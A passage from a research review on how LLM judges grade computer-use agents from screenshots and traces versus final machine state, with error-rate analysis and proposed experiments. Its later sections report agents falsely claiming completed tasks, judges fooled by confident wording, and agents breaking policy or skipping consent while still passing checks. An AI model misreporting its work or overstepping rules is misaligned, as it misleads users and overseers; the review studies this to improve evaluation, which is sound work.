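AgentHorizon avoids part of the problem because its reviewers did not have to identify failures from the screen. They knew from the design that a swapped recording showed someone carrying out a different instruction. The success labels are less reliable, because a person can forget to save a file and the reviewers had no application state to check. In some of the 327 excluded recordings, the screen may not have shown whether the task succeeded. If so, the review removed the cases in which a trace judge would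 do worst. Lù and colleagues also did not measure how often independent reviewers agreed.

Zhai and colleagues describe their e-commerce labels as human-verified but do not say what the annotators examined. The 95.8% figure is strong evidence for trace judges if annotators could look up the orders in the company's system, but much weaker evidence if they only replayed the runs.

Labelling from recordings is common elsewhere too. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 phone runs from video, screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time and discussed the cases where they disagreed. Discussion can correct a careless reading, but it cannot show whether the phone actually saved a setting. The agent's reasoning could also mislead the annotators, since it may describe a failed step as complete.

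The problem is more serious in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, which used recordings to decide whether checker scripts had wrongly failed a run. Two models labelled 150 runs, and people reviewed 104 of them by replaying screenshots. If a spreadsheet looks right but contains a typed number where the task required a formula, this method could count a correct script as wrong.

In *SCALECUA* (2026), expert reviewers inspected both the recording and the machine's final state for 160 runs. Automatically written checker scripts, which could read that state, agreed with the experts on only 82.5% of runs. Trace judges in other studies have scored higher, but against labels based only on the trace, so their scores don't show that they grade better than the scripts.

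None of the studies of well-designed trace judges used reviewers like SCALECUA's. The closest evidence is from Cui and colleagues' OSWorld runs, whose labels came largely from scripts that read the final state. On those runs, the judge that could inspect the machine beat the best trace judges by about seven to eight points.

### Which explanation fits which task?

When a user wants information from a website, such as an opening time or the cheapest car that meets certain conditions, most poor agreement is due to the judge's design. The evidence is in the pages the agent visited, and a careful reader can find the errors in the Porsche and Coursera examples. Checking the agent's files would add little, because the agent may not have created any.

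For purchases and bookings, the trace usually includes a confirmation page, and good design helps a judge notice a wrong date or an unwanted extra. Rosset and colleagues' labels cannot show whether the company recorded the booking correctly.

Judging visible desktop work, such as drawing a logo or posting a message, also depends heavily on the judge's design. In AgentHorizon, judges using the same model got a range of scores, which shows that judges often miss evidence they already have. Even the best judge got about a fifth of the hard cases wrong, though, and the benchmark does not include the crashes, stalled programs and gradual drift that are common when agents do the work.

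Missing evidence matters most for saved settings, spreadsheet formulas and exported files. A judge with a better reading procedure can find an action that implies the right result, but it cannot confirm a result the recording does not contain. The Microsoft comparison used office tasks of this kind, with labels based on the files. Bad judge design could explain much of its 40% agreement. The smaller gap on Cui and colleagues' OSWorld runs is a better guide to what access to the machine adds.

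Newer models may shift this balance, since most of these judges ran on models such as GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, all weaker than the best models of December 2026. The newest judge model in these studies is GPT-5.6, which *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) uses to track an agent's progress towards subgoals at each step. The paper reports that only GPT-5.6 models could handle a single request with hundreds of screenshots, which can reach 500 megabytes.

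A stronger model does not always make a better trace judge. On the in-house runs, the Universal Verifier's agreement with people rose from 78% with GPT-4o to 86% with GPT-5, then stayed between 84% and 86% through GPT-5.4. Errors in the human labels may explain some of this plateau. Better models should still miss fewer details in long recordings, but they will need access to the machine to check a file that never appeared on screen.

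## Do trace judges make agents look worse than they are, or better?

Trace judges can make agents look worse or better than they are. The WebRL judge that Shi and colleagues tested rejected all but one of 321 runs, which makes agents look almost useless. Yang and colleagues' finish gate accepted nearly every run it judged, which makes them look almost perfect. Both agreed with the reference labels less than half the time, so a low agreement rate doesn't show in which direction a judge errs.

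### The balance between two kinds of error

The success rate a judge reports is the share of runs it accepts. If *p* is the true success rate, *R* the judge's recall and *F* its false-positive rate, the reported rate is

*q* = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*

The first term counts the successes that the judge accepts, and the second counts the failures it accepts. Subtracting the true rate gives the error:

*q* − *p* = (1 − *p*)*F* − *p*(1 − *R*)

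This is the share of accepted failures minus the share of rejected successes. The judge understates success when it rejects more successes than it accepts failures, which happens when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + 1 − *R*)

The right-hand side is the judge's break-even rate. When the true success rate equals it, false acceptances and false rejections cancel, so the reported rate is correct however many individual verdicts are wrong. The hypothetical judge from the earlier agreement example had a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of about 6%, so its break-even rate is 10%. In that example, 10 of 100 runs succeeded and the judge accepted 10, but only 5 of those it accepted had succeeded. If the same judge graded 90 successes and 90 failures, it would report a success rate of 28% instead of 50%.

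A single judge can therefore overstate the success rates of weak agents and understate those of strong ones. Suppose its recall is 75% and its false-positive rate is 28%. Its break-even rate is then 53%. An agent that completes 20% of its tasks would appear to complete 37%, and one that completes 80% would appear to complete 66%. The judge still ranks the two correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 28.

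### What does 40% agreement allow?

Jaye and colleagues inferred from about 40% agreement that trace-based evaluation may understate what agents achieve. At 40% agreement, the judge is wrong about 60% of runs. If it understates success, more than half of those errors, and so more than 30% of all runs, must be successes that it rejected. The true success rate must then be above 30%.

CORPGEN's headline completion rate was 15.2%. At that rate, even if the judge rejected every success, those errors would account for only 15.2 of the 60 percentage points of disagreement. The other 44.8 points would have to be failures that it accepted, so its reported success rate would be at least 44.8%, about three times the true rate.

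However, the 15.2% success rate comes from the main experiments, and the rate among the 11 runs used to compare the judges is unknown. The trace judge was wrong about six or seven of those runs, so it could have understated success only if at least four of the 11 succeeded. If the runs were drawn at random from a set with a 15.2% success rate, that would happen about 7% of the time. But the researchers may have chosen a more even mix of successes and failures, which would be a sensible way to test a judge.

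By the same reasoning, a judge with 40% agreement can overstate success only if the true rate is below 70%. If the true rate is between 30% and 70%, the judge could overstate or understate it. Suppose 50 of 100 runs succeeded. A judge that rejected 45 successes and accepted 15 failures would give a success rate of 20%, while one that rejected 15 successes and accepted 45 failures would give 80%. Both would agree with the labels on 40 of the 100 runs.

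### Reported and true rates in larger tests

Several larger studies publish enough detail to work out whether trace judges made agents look better or worse than they were. The table covers Shi and colleagues' GUI-RewardBench, the OSWorld and ScienceBoard runs on which Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA, and the hard set of AgentHorizon, Lù and colleagues' collection of human recordings with swapped instructions. DistRL is a training system for phone agents, and its judge reads screenshots. The papers do not state the break-even rates or most of the reported rates, but both can be calculated from their published counts and percentages.

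| Runs | Judge | True rate | Reported rate | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GUI-RewardBench | DistRL, screenshots | 53.3% | 37.7% | 15% |
| GUI-RewardBench | GPT-5.5 with access to the machine | 47.4% | 39.3% | 17% |
| OSWorld | Final screenshot | 44.3% | 48.8% | 53% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 44.3% | 39.3% | 33% |
| ScienceBoard | Final screenshot | 23.7% | 33.1% | 38% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 23.7% | 18.3% | 12% |
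| AgentHorizon, hard set | GPT-5.5 searching the trace with Codex | 43.0% | 36.6% | 26% |
| AgentHorizon, hard set | Qwen 3.6 27B, whole trace in one request | 43.0% | 62.3% | 86% |

GUI-RewardBench gives the best support for Jaye and colleagues' inference. All four screenshot judges in its main comparison understated the agents' success rate, three of them by 15 to 17 points and WebRL by 53. The three judges that could open files also understated it, but only by 5 to 10 points. The true success rate differs between the two groups of judges because replaying and inspecting the runs changed some outcomes. On these runs, judging by screenshots made the agents look worse than they were, and access to the machine reduced the error.

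By contrast, the judge with one screenshot overstated success by 4.5 points on OSWorld and 9.4 on ScienceBoard, while VeriCUA, which could read stored data, understated it. Switching from the screenshot judge to VeriCUA would lower the agent's score by 9 points on OSWorld and 15 on ScienceBoard.

Whether the judges overstate or understate success on OSWorld also depends on whether the labels are right. The official checker wrongly failed about 18 runs, and counting them as successes would raise the success rate from 44.3% to about 49%. The screenshot judge's 48.8% would then be almost exactly right, and VeriCUA would understate success by about 10 points instead of 5.

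AgentHorizon shows that a judge's overall score reveals little about whether it understates or overstates success. GPT-5.5 and Qwen have similar balanced accuracy on the same items, but GPT-5.5 accepts 71.8% of the correctly paired recordings and 10% of the swapped ones, while Qwen accepts 93.8% and 38.5%. As a result, GPT-5.5 reports 37% success and Qwen reports 62%, on a set where 43% of the pairings are correct. That 43% reflects the makeup of the set, not an agent's success rate.

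A break-even rate depends on both the judge and the runs it is judging. With the same model and the same simple format, the final-screenshot judge had a break-even rate of 53% on OSWorld and 38% on ScienceBoard. Changing the model can matter even more. When Rosset and colleagues switched the WebVoyager judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, its break-even rate on their in-house runs fell from about 65% to 19%. On such runs, the older version would overstate most agents' success, and the newer one would understate the success of any agent that completed more than a fifth of its tasks.

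### The rule for missing evidence

In the "Export complete" example, the judge that accepts every run overstates success, and the one that rejects every run understates it. A judge that accepts 70 of the 100 runs at random reports the correct success rate, 70%, but gets about 42 verdicts wrong. All three judges have the same evidence and differ only in how they handle missing evidence.

This rule can change the result more when evidence is missing more often. If 90 of 100 traces showed whether the agent had succeeded and the other ten were ambiguous, the choice of rule could change the reported rate by at most ten percentage points.

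Shi and colleagues' judge counts a condition as met only on explicit evidence, so a file or setting it fails to find counts as an unmet condition. This helps explain why the judge understated success even with access to the machine.

Screenshots can also mislead a judge into rejecting a good run. In one of their examples, an agent had to copy numbers in a spreadsheet and pad them with zeros to seven digits. It updated the file with a command, but the open spreadsheet window did not refresh. The screenshot judge saw the old values and rejected the run, while the judge with access to the file read it and accepted the run. This kind of error directly supports Jaye and colleagues' concern, because the screenshot judge rejected work the agent had done.

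VeriCUA can abstain, so the success rate it produces depends on how abstentions are counted. On OSWorld, counting them as failures gives the 39.3% in the table, counting them as successes would give about 61%, and leaving them out would give about 50%. The true rate, by the official labels, was 44.3%. On ScienceBoard, the same three choices give 18%, 48% and 26%, and the true rate was 23.7%.

Abstentions are most informative when evaluators report them separately. "39% accepted, 22% undecided" shows how much the result depends on the rule for counting undecided runs, which a single success rate hides. Most trace judges have to answer yes or no, so that rule is implicit in the prompt or in how the model tends to handle unclear cases.

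### Why judges reject good phone runs

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (August 2026) compares 30 trace judges, which combine six judging methods with five models, on the same 931 phone runs. People labelled 52.8% of the runs successful. The share of runs each judge called successful, calculated from its precision and recall, ranges from 36% to 71%. Sixteen judges overstate the success rate, 13 understate it, and one almost exactly matches the human figure.

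Anyone can do the same check when a paper reports precision and recall, because on a given set of runs

*q* / *p* = recall / precision

A judge whose recall is lower than its precision understates success on that set. One whose recall is higher overstates it.

Two judges tested on the study's 205 AndroidWorld runs agreed with human labels equally often, but one underreported success and the other overreported it. Both used the researchers' own simple method, one with GPT-5.2 and the other with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and each made 23 mistakes, for an agreement of 88.8%. People had labelled 78 of the runs (38%) successful. The GPT-5.2 judge rejected 19 of those and accepted four failures, so it reported 31% success. The Qwen judge rejected five and accepted 18 failures, so it reported 44%.

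The researchers then trained two phone agents, each rewarded by one of the judges. At its best point in training, the agent rewarded by the stricter GPT-5.2 judge completed 42.6% of a set of easy tasks, versus 39.9% for the one rewarded by Qwen. This fits the idea that accepted failures do more harm in training. But the two agents tied at 25.9% on the full task set at the end of training, and the researchers call the comparison only suggestive.

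To find out why judges fail, the researchers examined runs that at least four of five existing methods got wrong when using the same model. With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such runs, of which 30 were rejected successes and 18 were accepted failures. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B there were 78, and 71 of them were accepted failures. The traces and judging methods were the same, so the difference came from the models.

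The 30 successes that GPT-5-mini rejected fall into four groups:

| Cause | Runs | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Last-frame anchoring | 12 | The agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen, so the judge did not see the folder in the final image |
| Unfamiliar success state | 9 | The task was to "start chatting", and the judge expected a sent message when opening a new conversation was enough |
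| Invisible state change | 7 | The agent added songs to a playing queue through a menu but never opened the queue |
| Verification gap | 2 | The agent edited a profile, but no image showed the account switching to private |

Only the last two groups, nine runs in all, involve evidence missing from the trace. In the other 21, the judge overlooked an earlier screenshot or misunderstood the task. These runs were unusually hard, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that judges often reject successful runs because they misread the trace or the task, which access to the phone would not necessarily fix.

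A judge can overstate success even when the trace contains the evidence of failure. Most of the failures that Qwen accepted had visible faults. In 27, the agent broke a condition, for instance by choosing a car park that was not the nearest. In another 27, it completed only part of the task, and in 17 the judge accepted a screen that only resembled the right one.

Because the annotators worked from recordings, they could not open the playing queue either. A judge that rejected that run might have been right.

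The AndroidWorld checker scripts, which read the phone's stored state, rejected ten of the 78 runs that people had judged successful and accepted only one of the 127 that people had judged failures. The scripts may have wrongly rejected some of the ten. Others may have looked finished on the screen when they were not, which would mean that people who judge from traces also tend to overstate success.

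### When the agent claims success

Traces often contain the agent's own account of its work, which can make a judge more likely to accept that work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies cases where that account is false. Its main data are 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which agents call functions to change bookings, orders and accounts. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. An agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund.

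These false successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. In telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, they made up 3%. The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani identified claims of success by matching phrases in the agent's last message. People who checked 200 failures by hand agreed with that classification 91.5% of the time.

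Five models then judged a sample of 295 runs under several sets of instructions. Advani measured how well they separated false successes from true ones using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64 when it could not see the agent's closing message and 0.58 when it could. It scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's full task specification.

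The judges seem to have relied on confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs 0.27 to 0.36 more successful when the final message claimed completion than when it admitted failure. Part of that difference is reasonable, because an admission of failure is good evidence that the run failed. But the judges gave similar credit to confident claims whether or not they were true.

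A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training, so the transcripts contained useful signals that the judges missed. But the classifier had learned from labelled examples, and its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. It had learned wording specific to each kind of task, not how to check whether the agent had done the work.

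Signals other than confident wording can also mislead judges. Advani ran a similar test on AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in personal apps and record success or failure at the end. The judges saw a list of the agent's calls but no closing message. The best AUROC for separating false claims of success from honest reports of failure was 0.54. Judges tended to take a long, complex series of calls as a sign of completion, even when none of the calls had changed anything.

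These results make it plausible that trace judges overstate agents' success rates, but they do not measure whether they do. AUROC describes how a judge ranks runs, not how many it accepts, so a judge that scores 0.64 could still reject nearly everything. The effect on the success rate also depends on how often agents falsely claim success. In tau2-bench, 82% of runs succeeded and 6% were false successes. A judge that accepted every false success and made no other mistakes would report a success rate of about 89%, an overstatement of 6 points. The overstatement could be much larger for an agent that fails more often.

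The agents in Advani's study did not operate a screen, and most of the judges were models from 2024 and 2025. Sun and colleagues found that computer-using agents also reported completing tasks that they had not. VeriCUA rejected about 80% of these false reports, more than either the screenshot judge or the generated scripts did.

### Correcting the reported rate

If an evaluator knows a judge's recall and false-positive rate, the first equation can be turned round to estimate the true success rate:

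*p* = (*q* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Suppose a judge accepts 400 of 1,000 new runs. On a labelled sample of similar runs, it accepted 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures. The estimated success rate is (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 43%, which is three points higher than the judge's acceptance rate.

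The correction assumes that the two error rates stay the same, and published results show that it can fail badly when they change. Correcting the final-screenshot judge's 33.1% on ScienceBoard with its error rates from OSWorld gives 11%, which is further from the true rate of 23.7% than the uncorrected figure. Doing the same with VeriCUA turns a reported 18.3% into 8%.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by labelling a random sample of the runs they want to score. The sample has to be fairly large, because with 100 labelled runs, 43 of them successful, the margin of error would be about 12 points for a recall of 80% and about 8 points for a false-positive rate of 10%. The annotators should also open the files, or the correction will include their errors about results they could not see.

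The formula is unreliable when recall and the false-positive rate are close together, because the judge's verdicts then barely depend on whether a run succeeded. In AgentHorizon's hard set, Gemma 4 26B-A4B with search tools accepted 70.5% of the correct recordings and 71.8% of the swapped ones. Because those rates differ by only 1.3 points, a one-point change in the reported rate would move the estimate by about 77 points. The formula can also give a negative success rate, for example if a judge with a false-positive rate of 28% accepts only 20% of a new set. A negative result is a sign that the judge's error rates have changed.

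A judge can rank agents correctly even when its estimates of their success rates are wrong. It will do so if its recall is higher than its false-positive rate and both are the same for every agent. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, the most accurate judge ranked 24 combinations of agent and benchmark almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). The lowest correlation for any judge was 0.69.

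Error rates can differ between agents, especially when the judge shares a model with one of them, as the trace judge in the Microsoft comparison did. The phone researchers tested for this by comparing how leniently each judge treated agents from its own model family with how leniently judges built on other models treated them. Across all six methods, Qwen judges wrongly passed a Qwen agent's failed runs about 9 percentage points less often than expected. GPT-5-mini judges showed no clear difference overall, but with the simple method alone, the GPT-5-mini judge wrongly passed the GPT-5-mini agent's failed runs about 11 points more often than expected (95% confidence interval 1 to 21 points, based on 56 failed runs).

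## Does the problem grow as tasks get longer?

Jaye and colleagues' inference was specifically about long-horizon tasks. There are good reasons to expect trace judges to do worse on such tasks, but little data on whether they do. The clearest breakdown of verdicts by run length, from Nam and colleagues' web tasks, shows no steady decline, but it covers only runs of up to 50 steps.

An agent can take many steps on a simple task because it is stuck, so a long run does not always mean a long task. In *OSWorld-Pro*, agents took an average of 6.2 steps on each subgoal they completed and 18.8 on each impossible one they attempted. Claude Opus 5 once took 59 steps that had nothing to do with its goal.

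### Why long tasks might be harder to judge

A longer task usually leaves more results to check, in more places. In an example from *OS-Omni*, an agent preparing a small event has to fill a shopping cart, update a budget, create calendar entries, export a document and send a message. By the time it sends the message, the other results have left the screen. The trace may include earlier views of them, but it may never show the exported document. Opening the files helps directly with this problem.

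Long runs also produce more screenshots than many models accept in one request, a limit that may have affected the Microsoft comparison. Evaluators then have to drop images, shrink them or split them into batches. Lù and colleagues shrank their screenshots and, for models with smaller input limits, also tiled four into one image. Nam and colleagues point out that shrinking loses small details, while splitting separates images that a judge needs to compare. A model that accepts more images would reduce this problem without needing access to the machine.

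Even when every screenshot is available, the judge may overlook the one that matters. In one of Lù and colleagues' recordings, which was 195 steps long, the person published changelog text that the user had not requested. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as the judge, accepted the run. It chose which screenshots to open, and across the benchmark it opened about eight per recording.

The mistake that causes a run to fail can happen long before the run ends. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) tests whether models can find the original error in a failed run. The median distance from that error to the end of the run was between 24 and 186 steps, depending on the source of the runs. A judge that sees only the last 15 steps would miss the original error in most of these runs, though it might still notice the consequences. In the logo task where a person drew a pentagon instead of a triangle, the wrong shape was on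 the canvas at step 38 and still visible in the finished design at step 105. But if an agent copies a figure from the wrong column into a tidy report, the last screens will look fine, and so will the report file unless the judge checks it against the source.

### A simple model

Suppose a task has *n* requirements, and for each one there is an independent probability *v* that the trace shows whether it was met. A strict judge that accepts a run only if it sees proof of every requirement will accept a successful run with probability *v*ⁿ. If *v* is 0.95, the judge's recall is 60% for a task with 10 requirements and 36% for one with 20.

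A lenient judge accepts a run unless it detects a failure. It never rejects a success, but it accepts a failed run if every fault is hidden. It accepts a run with a single fault 5% of the time, however long the task is.

The effect on the reported success rate also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If the agent meets each requirement with probability *s*, then

true success rate = *s*ⁿ

strict judge's rate = (*sv*)ⁿ

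lenient judge's rate = (1 − *v*(1 − *s*))ⁿ

With *s* and *v* both at 0.95, the results are:

| Requirements | True success rate | Strict judge reports | Lenient judge reports |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95.0% | 90.3% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 35.8% | 61.5% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 12.9% | 37.8% |

The strict judge's error is much larger because a single hidden requirement makes it reject a good run, while the lenient judge errs only when a requirement is both unmet and hidden. Jaye and colleagues' concern about long tasks is therefore well founded if trace judges demand proof of every requirement, but length adds little error in this model if they pass any run without a visible fault. In practice, a lenient judge may also overlook visible faults among hundreds of screenshots, which would lower *v* as runs get longer.

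A study that reports only raw agreement at each length could miss the strict judge's decline. In this example, the judge agrees with the true outcome on 76% of runs with 10 requirements and 77% with 20, even though its recall falls from 60% to 36%. Fewer of the longer runs succeed, so the judge has fewer successes to reject wrongly.

An artifact judge's recall also falls as requirements are added, because the probabilities of confirming each one still multiply. If the judge can confirm each met requirement with probability 0.98, its recall is 82% for 10 requirements and 67% for 20. Its lead over the strict trace judge grows from 3 percentage points for one requirement to 22 for 10 and 31 for 20.

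With the 80% pass mark that Shi and colleagues use and the same 95% chance of confirming each condition, their judge would accept 91% of successful runs on tasks with 10 conditions and 98% on tasks with 20. But it would also accept 63% of runs that actually missed one condition on tasks with 10 conditions, and 93% on tasks with 20.

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the model. One save can commit twenty edits, so a judge that can't confirm the save can't confirm any of them. An agent that reopens the finished file and scrolls through it can reveal many results at once. Later steps can also prove that earlier ones worked, as when an agent attaches a file it exported to an email. If all 10 requirements are visible together in 95% of runs, the strict judge's recall is 95%, rather than the 60% that independence implies.

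Uneven visibility has the opposite effect. If nine requirements are always visible and the tenth is visible half the time, average visibility is still 95%, but recall is 50%. A single saved setting that never appears on the screen can affect recall more than the number of steps in the task.

OSWorld-Pro describes the original OSWorld tasks as mostly having a single subgoal. If the judges in the Microsoft comparison graded tasks one at a time, most judgments therefore covered few requirements across which errors could compound.

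### Subgoals over longer runs

OSWorld-Pro, from Nvidia, is the most detailed test of judges on tasks with many dependent parts. Its 305 tasks average 9.2 subgoals each, which the agent must complete in order. In one task, the agent must create a workbook of quarterly finances with formulas and a chart, then a report with a table based on the workbook, then a presentation that uses the chart.

Annotators marked which subgoal the agent was working on at every step of a recorded run, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. This produced more than 67,000 labels and took over 5,000 hours. A reviewer labelled each run independently before giving the annotator feedback, so the judge's score can be compared with a human score.

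The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, received the whole run in one request. The first four rows of the table use macro-F1. This metric gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Which subgoal is this step for? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
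| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Did the agent ever complete the subgoal? (accuracy) | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| What share of the task's subgoals did it complete? (100 minus the average error in points) | 93.0 | 96.0 |

The judge recognised finished subgoals nearly as well as a person, but it was much worse at recognising progress and dead ends. It called a subgoal impossible at 5.1% of steps, compared with 15.3% for the annotators.

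The judge is 94.1% accurate per subgoal, but if errors were independent, it would get every subgoal right in only about 57% of tasks with the average 9.2 subgoals. Human reviewers would do so in about 66%. The real figures are probably higher because errors in dependent subgoals tend to occur together. The paper doesn't report them, although its main ranking counts the tasks in which an agent completed every feasible subgoal. They can't be inferred from the last row of the table either, because a wrongly accepted subgoal can cancel out a wrongly rejected one in the same task.

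The runs used to test the judge were also shorter than some of the runs it later graded. These human-labelled runs averaged 55 steps, and the longest had 149. The agents in the ranking could take up to 250 steps, and one of them, Minimax M3, averaged 201. There are no human labels to show how accurate the judge was on runs that long.

Getting a long run into the judge was itself a problem. The researchers first asked a separate question about each combination of step and subgoal, which took about 500 questions for an average run just to identify what each step was for. They then tried going through the steps in order while keeping track of earlier answers, which was slow. Sending everything at once worked, except with Claude, Gemini and open models, which returned errors about request size, image count or context length.

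An average run used about 145,000 input tokens, or roughly 2,600 per step. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls in *OSWorld 2.0*. At the same rate per step, a workflow with that many steps would need about 830,000 input tokens.

Even with the screenshots in the request, the judge's accuracy depended on how much it reasoned. Given the same screenshots, GPT-5.6 Sol judged 83.8% of subgoals correctly with reasoning switched off and 94.1% at the highest reasoning setting.

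None of this tests whether hidden results accumulate over a long task, because the annotators also worked from the trace. If an agent typed the totals into the quarterly workbook instead of using formulas, and never selected those cells, both the judge and the annotators could have missed it.

### What happens to accuracy as runs get longer?

Nam and colleagues break down their comparison of ways to show a judge the screenshots into three ranges of length. The figures are agreement with human labels:

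| What the judge received | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Notes transcribed from each screenshot | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| The whole run as reduced images | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Groups of eight images, with earlier text | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Groups of eight images only | 63% | 58% | 58% |

The paper concludes that judges given raw images do worse "especially for longer trajectories". The table supports this only weakly, because agreement fell by 5 to 12 points between the short and medium runs but then stayed level or recovered. The judge that used transcribed notes did best on the medium runs.

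The groups are also small. The paper doesn't give their sizes, but the percentages and the total of 115 correct verdicts out of 126 fit groups of 71, 36 and 19 runs. A single verdict would then change accuracy on the longest runs by about five points, and chance could easily produce any of the declines in the table. How the judge received the evidence mattered more than length. Even on the shortest runs, transcription beat the other methods by 17 to 26 points.

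The longest runs may also have been easier to judge because many of them were probably outright failures, which the judge and the annotators seldom disagreed about. Successful runs averaged between 12 and 28 steps, depending on the agent and the language, while agents that got into trouble could continue to the 50-step limit.

Length and failure are confounded in other collections too. Rosset and colleagues found 707 runs in AgentRewardBench that had exceeded the step budget, and people had labelled 94% of them failures. A judge that rejected all of these runs without examining them would therefore score 94% accuracy on them. *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual agent benchmark, likewise found that across nine models, success generally fell as runs grew longer, most sharply once a run passed the usual length of a successful one. To separate the effects of length and failure, a study would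 need to report a judge's recall and false-positive rate at each length.

Models get worse at finding the exact step where a run went wrong as runs get longer. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), existing methods found the critical error in 35% to 50% of short runs but in fewer than 15% of long ones. The paper's own method stayed above 20%. In *DeFA* (2026), the best method found the right step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130.

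Part of that decline occurs because a longer run has more steps to choose from. A random guess is right 10% of the time in a run of 10 steps and 1% of the time in a run of 100. A judge can tell that a report is missing without knowing which of 100 steps caused it. These studies show that it is hard to trace an error to its cause in a long run, which matters most when an early mistake leaves no visible sign at the end.

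Lù and colleagues' benchmark has much longer runs, up to 358 steps, but they do not report accuracy by length. The best judge scored about 12 points lower on their hard test set than on their easier one, although the median lengths were almost identical, at 122 and 118 steps. Length therefore does not explain the gap, which most likely comes from how subtle the broken requirements were in the hard set. All the runs were long, however, so this does not show how the same judge would do on ten-step tasks. The judges also had no files or application state to inspect.

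Shi and colleagues' benchmark has the opposite limitation. Their judge could open files, but only 50 of the 321 runs took more than 20 steps. With 50 runs, the margin of error on an accuracy of 80% is about 11 points, which is larger than the gain they measured from giving the judge access to the machine.

### An experiment that would separate length from access

None of these studies varied both task length and the judge's access to the results. A direct test would have the same judge model assess the same short and long runs with only the trace, with only the files and application state, and with both. People with access to everything would label the runs.

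Researchers could write workflows with 20 requirements, then cut each one down to its first 10 and its first five. All three versions would begin with the same work in the same programs. If a judge assessed the third requirement correctly in the five-requirement version but not in the 20-requirement version, the 15 extra requirements would be a likely cause. Comparing unrelated short and long tasks could not show this, because the long ones might involve harder software.

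Each judge would need its own copy of the finished machine, so that one inspection couldn't change the evidence for the next. The judges would also need the same computing budget and, in the conditions with a trace, every screenshot. Another group of people would judge from the trace alone, to distinguish cases where the trace lacks the evidence from cases where the model misreads it. Their answers would also give a direct estimate of *v* and show whether hidden requirements tend to occur together.

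The researchers should include similar numbers of successes and failures at each length. With about 70 successful runs per length, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 60% to 36%, the decline in the model above. They would need several hundred per length to detect a small change in the advantage of file access.

OS-Omni already has much of what this would need. People take an average of 67.5 steps to complete its tasks, compared with 15 for OSWorld's, and it records traces and checks the final state. Of its 300 tasks, 180 use purpose-built applications whose stored data the researchers control. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeds 68.5% of the time, so running each task once would supply roughly 200 successes and 100 failures. A single set of runs on OSWorld 2.0 would supply fewer than 30 successes.

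If Jaye and colleagues are right, the trace judge's recall will fall faster than the artifact judge's as tasks get longer, and the reported success rate will fall further below the true one. If both judges' recall falls at the same rate, long tasks are harder to judge with either method, and opening the files will not fix that. If the trace judge's false-positive rate rises while its recall holds steady, trace-based evaluation makes agents look better on long tasks than they are.

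## What does inspecting only the results miss, and how can the two be combined?

An artifact judge can check only what an agent left behind, but instructions often also restrict how the agent may do the work. If an agent reads a confidential folder while preparing a report, the finished report may be identical to one from an agent that never opened the folder.

### What the final state leaves open

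An agent can break rules and still reach the right final state. *Soteria* (2026), a paper about enforcing rules while agents run, describes a tau2-bench task in which a customer asked an airline agent to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class to make it eligible, then cancelled both. The paper counts the upgrade as a workaround that the airline's policy does not permit. The agent also skipped a required check on whether the customer had already flown any of the flights. It still received full credit on the benchmark because the final database matched the expected one.

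Graders also cannot tell from a final record whether the agent asked for confirmation first, as with the invoice paid without approval. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, includes the order of events in its grade. If the agent's instructions call for explicit confirmation, it must pause after looking up the facts and before making an irreversible change, which graders can check in the trace.

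Such requirements are common in customer service. *PolicyGuard* (2026) breaks tau2-bench's airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 of them depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. A checker given only the details of a proposed action cannot verify those 29. A checker given the whole final database might verify a few of them, but it would still lack the conversation.

Agents try to skip required steps fairly often. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes software that blocks forbidden actions before they take effect. In 1,968 tau2-bench runs, it blocked 246 actions, most often because the agent had not retrieved required information or obtained the customer's consent. The agent still completed the task in 160 of the 199 runs with a blocked action. A correct final database is therefore weak evidence that an agent never attempted a forbidden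 action.

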